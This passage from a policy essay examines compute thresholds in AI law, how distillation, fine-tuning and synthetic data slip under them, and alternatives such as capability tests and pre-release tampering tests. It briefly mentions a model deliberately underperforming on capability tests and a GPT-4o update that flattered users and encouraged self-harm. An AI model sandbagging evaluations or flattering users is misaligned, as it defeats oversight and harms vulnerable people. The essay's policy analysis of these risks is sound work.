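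The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, a ban aimed at laws including SB 53 and RAISE. But none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. A state could therefore restore New York's distillation clause, or write a broader one, whatever Congress decides about the 10^26 threshold.

### Which operations count?

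Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, discuss fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models, including distillation, as possible gaps in such laws. Both can preserve or improve a model's abilities while reducing the compute that its developer has to count. How large the gap is depends on whose operations go into the total. For the example, with R1 as the teacher, the total grows like this:

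| Operations included | Total |
|---|---|
| The developer's further training | 8 × 10^20 FLOP |
| + writing the teacher's solutions | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| + pretraining the base model | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| + training the teacher | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The second row assumes that R1 wrote 4.3 billion tokens, with 2 operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters. The last row is more than 9,000 times the first but still below 10^25. With R1 as the teacher, no method of counting would put this model over any of the main thresholds.

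A stronger teacher would change that. If the teacher's training took 10^26 FLOP, the total in the last row would be about 1.04 × 10^26, above both the EU and the American thresholds. The small developer's own compute would be less than 0.001% of that total.

None of the texts in force clearly counts the teacher's training toward the student's compute total. California and New York count the original training run and later modifications of the same model, but the teacher is a different model. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which helps interpret the law, counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Generating the teacher's answers fits that wording well, but training the teacher fits it poorly because the developer was trying to build the teacher and may not have known about the student.

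Counting all of the teacher model's training compute toward a distilled model would also cover too much. A company or a student doing homework would be treated as having made a frontier model if they fine-tuned a small model on a thousand customer-service replies from a model trained with 10^26 operations. New York's clause dealt with this by requiring the distillation itself to cost at least $5 million, which also excluded any distillation a small developer could afford.

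Generating synthetic data is simpler in principle but hard to measure. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. A developer who buys answers from a commercial service knows neither how many chips the company used nor how many parameters the model has, so it can only guess from the price. The error hardly matters in the example, because even if the teacher had used a hundred times as many operations as R1 to generate its answers, that would add only 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the base model's compute.

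The guess matters more for a small developer that pretrains on synthetic text, because writing the text can take as much compute as the training. Published datasets also make it hard to decide who should count that compute. Niklaus and colleagues used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to write a corpus that anyone can download. If a thousand developers trained on it and each had to count the writing, the same work would be counted a thousand times. But if none of them had to, a company could exclude the compute used to write its synthetic data from its own total by publishing the data.

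Failed runs probably don't count under any of these laws. California's definition refers to the "original training run". Recital 111 seems not to cover a discarded run either, because it added nothing to the final model's capabilities. Twenty failed attempts at the example would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, too little to matter. Failed runs can matter a lot at a large company, since Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A company could stay under a threshold while using several times that limit to find a recipe that works. But if a law counted every experiment, the total would reflect the company's research budget more than the model.

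Compute-threshold laws also need a rule for whether compute used for safety work counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for standards that would be harder to game, would be more consistent between companies and countries, and would not discourage developers from reducing risks. If training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts towards the threshold, a developer just below 10^26 has a reason to do less of it.

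### Rewriting the definitions

Lawmakers have tried or proposed several changes, but most of them would still not cover the $1,500 student model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for modified models. In its final version, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This test would have settled who is responsible for a heavily modified model and deliberately exempted small developers.

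A second fix is to let an agency update the definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains how Congress could put a general definition in the law and let a regulator write a more technical one. The regulator could then add a rule on synthetic data or distillation without a new act. California's SB 53 takes a weaker approach, directing the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should change the law's definitions.

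The July FRONTIER Act would have let its regulator change the thresholds in only one direction and given it no power to designate a model below them. The European Commission can designate an individual model below 10^25 FLOP, but it would need to find the model first, and the developer of a modified model this small doesn't have to report it.

Covering specialized models would require a different definition. Evo 2, a genome model, took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold of 10^23. But it generates DNA sequences, not language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. The American definitions require general output and a wide range of tasks, which would exclude a model trained only on DNA or proteins even if it used more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither the EU nor the two states have an equivalent of the revoked US order's lower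 threshold for biological models.

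## Should compute thresholds be kept, changed or replaced?

Compute thresholds still work well for identifying the new frontier models that regulators should test first. But they do little about a small developer who adapts a published model for a few thousand dollars, and lowering them would not help much. Testing models before companies publish the weights would do more, as would defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

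### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is easier and much cheaper to measure than a model's abilities, but is a rougher guide to danger. They conclude that exceeding a compute threshold should trigger only cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, and that any expensive duties should depend on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment. The EU AI Act also lets a company show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

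*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer in autumn 2024, argues that regulators should start with the largest models because new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in those trained with the most compute. A regulator could test every model above the current frontier and raise the threshold if it found nothing dangerous. Without a threshold, it would have to test thousands of models, nearly all of them harmless, and according to the essay, the expense would put many startups out of business.

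Later defenders make similarly modest claims. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* treats compute as a way to pre-select models for closer attention. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls it a useful pre-screen but says it does not govern what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and says lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

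This argument is strongest when a capability is new. When the first model to have it is tested, defenders learn that they have limited time to prepare. After someone publishes a comparable model, the filter helps much less. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because many downstream developers fine-tune the same model and nobody could remeasure it every time. That is practical, but it means no regulator ever tests the $1,500 student model from the previous section.

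Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer by setting the threshold about ten times lower. This would allow for better post-training, which they don't expect to make up for several generations of pretraining. Lowering the EU threshold by that much would have covered DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen base model in the example, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. But the buffer may need to be larger for particular skills, judging by how much Z.ai's post-training improved GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

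### Does compute still track danger?

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gives two reasons: better data and distillation improve a model without more compute, and the harm a model can do depends on what its training data contained and where people use it. Cohere compares the thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, regardless of whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in how they are regulated.

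Cohere's comparison of Meta's Llama-3 8B with Falcon 180B is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, but developers now train small models on far more text, so the difference in training compute is smaller than the difference in size.

Mertens and colleagues' estimate that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier also counts against the critics, although it relies on some doubtful compute figures. Both sides can be right, because training compute rose so much between generations of frontier models that the increase outweighed most differences in data and methods. Those differences still matter a great deal among models with similar compute. Compute is therefore a good predictor of where the next new capability will appear, but a model trained with little compute could still be harmful.

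Compute spent when people use a model also complicates thresholds. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could perform like one above it if someone ran it for longer. *Beyond Training* found no existing regime that attaches duties to compute spent during use.

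*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the gains from running a model for longer level off, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Counting this compute toward a legal threshold would also be awkward, because the amount depends on whether a user runs the model for a second or a month.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat models designed largely by other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the threshold that largely automates the discovery of a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. If the law covers the successor because of its origin, it is unclear whether it also covers the next generation, or how much human researchers must contribute to a design for the resulting model to be exempt.

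### Why moving the threshold doesn't settle it

A fixed threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper, including companies whose models are far from the frontier. It also misses a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve, because those models can be trained with less compute. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that if regulators raise the threshold to spare startups, they miss small models that have caught up with older large ones. Within 18 months of GPT-4's launch, he writes, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

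Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed thresholds will cover.

| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Most of those models will come from companies with large budgets. With $3 million, a small developer can afford about a fiftieth of 10^26 FLOP. If the operations a dollar buys double every two years, the same budget will buy 10^26 FLOP, the threshold, in about 11 years. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3- to 10-fold a year, the developer will be able to afford a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today in less than four years, even without cheaper chips. For at least seven years after that, it could train a model with that capability and stay below the threshold.

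A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with a small staff. But it would be worse at covering new models with older dangerous capabilities. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises 16-fold in two years, while the compute needed to reach today's dangerous capabilities falls 9- to 100-fold.

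Lowering the threshold would catch more of those models but take more work. Kumar and Manning's assumptions imply that each tenfold reduction adds about as many notable models as the one before, so a threshold at a thousandth of the largest run would cover around 45 a year. The real number would be much higher, because their database leaves out most small models. A threshold low enough to stop fraud would also stop ordinary commerce, since Puri found that scam and propaganda campaigns need less compute than common business tasks.

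Heim and Koessler accept that better methods are a reason to lower thresholds, but argue that thresholds should fall no faster than methods improve, since defenders may improve too. They also distinguish better methods from cheaper chips, which increase the number of developers a threshold covers but do not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable.

### Banning large training runs

Some proposals would ban training above a compute limit instead of attaching duties to such training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for verifying international agreements, four of which give numerical limits. The two loosest would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and regulate those above 10^25. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24, regulate those above 10^22, and ban post-training that uses more than 10^23.

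Peter Barnett of MIRI explains the reasoning for such a ban in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Its weights fit into about a terabyte, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that it is much easier to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. Under his plan, states would move AI chips into monitored data centers and let people keep running existing models. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the limit would soon stop working.

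Barnett thinks governments could lose this option without noticing. Chips could spread to places nobody can track, or a company could release a dangerous model. He considers both such a release and continued gains in efficiency almost impossible to reverse. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable. For now, he recommends measures that would cost less than a ban, including tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing in few hands, and encouraging small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them.

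The strictest plan would seriously restrict small developers who train from scratch. It would regulate training starting at about $14,000 of compute and ban it starting at about $1.4 million. This would have stopped Alibaba from training the Qwen base model in the example. But the plan would come too late for models that people have already downloaded, including this one, and the developer's further training takes only a twelfth of the compute at which regulation would begin.

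This approach would also be far more burdensome than a reporting rule. Rival powers would have to accept inspections, perhaps of military data centers, and governments would have to police research. Anyone who doubts that future models could be catastrophically dangerous will find this excessive. A milder version has reached Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities or the inputs to their development.

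### Testing abilities or regulating large companies

The alternatives to compute thresholds affect different routes to a dangerous model.

| Measure | Training from scratch | Training on a stronger model's outputs | Adapting a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties based on tested ability | If the developer releases the model | If the developer releases the model | If the developer releases the model |
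| Duties based on company size | No | Only through the teacher's owner | Only through large publishers |
| Tests before publishing weights | No | If the base or teacher is open-weight | Yes |
| Controls on hazardous biological data | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Limits on copying outputs | Only for synthetic data | If the teacher is closed | No |
| Better defences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cohere favors a trigger that covers the models scoring highest on a regularly updated set of tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI as models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Rankings like these would miss a small model that is dangerous in one field or is two years behind overall. *Frontier AI Auditing* also raises the possibility of separate triggers for particular risks, which would fit small developers better.

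But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Heim and Koessler add that a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Having outsiders run the tests would reduce these last two problems, but it can be expensive. An attempt on AISI's simulated network costs only $46 with GLM-5.2, but someone has to build the network, and biology tests need specialists. A person who trains a model in secret will also escape a rule based on capability tests.

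Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. A company-wide rule would cost small firms nothing, and it could also cover risks that have little to do with any one model, such as an employee stealing a secret training method. The idea already appears in a federal draft described in FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, a company needs more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers.

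A rule that applies only to big spenders exempts small developers by design, but it could still affect what they can download, because it could cover every model the big spenders publish, including mid-sized ones far below 10^25 FLOP. Which companies it covered would depend on the spending threshold. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 and might well have spent less than $1 billion on research, so a threshold of $1 billion could miss it, and a US law might not apply to it anyway.

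### Testing before anyone can download the weights

No one can control an open-weight model after it is published. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose larger version was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues want developers to try tampering with a model before releasing it, to see what others could turn it into. They also want developers to give limited access first and watch for unexpected uses.

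OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss for biology was a test of this kind. It measures what a small developer could make from the model, which is the cheapest route to a dangerous capability. The publisher bears most of the burden, though researchers who need open weights might have to wait. The result can go out of date if someone later finds better training data or a stronger teacher model, so a sensible publisher would leave a margin below the dangerous level.

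A testing requirement would work only if it covered the models that small developers use, many of which come from China. It would also need a compute threshold well below 10^26 FLOP, or a threshold based on the publisher's size. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect put that practice into law. Neither the practice nor the Act targets mid-sized base models.

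### Controlling hazardous biological data

Data is a more promising control point in biology than compute. Heim and Koessler say data quality matters much more for specialized biological tools than for general models. They also estimate that these tools take about a hundredth of the compute, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories. Cohere points out that developers could also have avoided the revoked US threshold for biological models by keeping the share of biological sequences in their training data low.

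Governments could ask publishers of general models to filter hazardous biology out of the training text, and ask owners of the most dangerous datasets to give access only to approved researchers. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment suggests that someone trying to undo the filtering would find the missing text harder to get than the compute. Restricting the datasets would make the text even harder to get, and would also affect people who train specialized models from scratch.

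Data restrictions would burden scientists, including vaccine developers, who would need permission to use data they can now download. Restrictions also come too late for anything already public, which includes most protein and DNA sequences. They make most sense for new experimental results that would teach a model which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering could also work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

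### Limiting copying, and preparing for what gets through

AI companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, capping their use and hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic and the US security agencies have pushed hardest against large-scale copying. These limits could slow a company that needs billions of tokens to train a broad rival, but they would barely affect a small developer who wants one skill. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first accusation averaged about 670 exchanges each, so two average accounts could have collected the thousand examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used. The developer could also distill an open-weight model, which has no accounts to monitor. Identity checks and hidden reasoning would also inconvenience honest customers and academic researchers.

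Defences don't depend on how the attacker got the model. Pilz and colleagues want governments and companies to prepare them as soon as a frontier model shows a dangerous ability. Ball reaches a similar position from the opposite political direction. He thinks governments should assume they don't control AI and should build institutions to keep order anyway. The burden of these defences falls on taxpayers, DNA suppliers and software maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

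A compute threshold can help by giving early warning, if someone acts on it. Faster Firefox updates, for example, would have closed the gap that Epoch AI's researchers exploited, whether an attacker used a frontier model, a downloaded model or one a small developer had trained at home.
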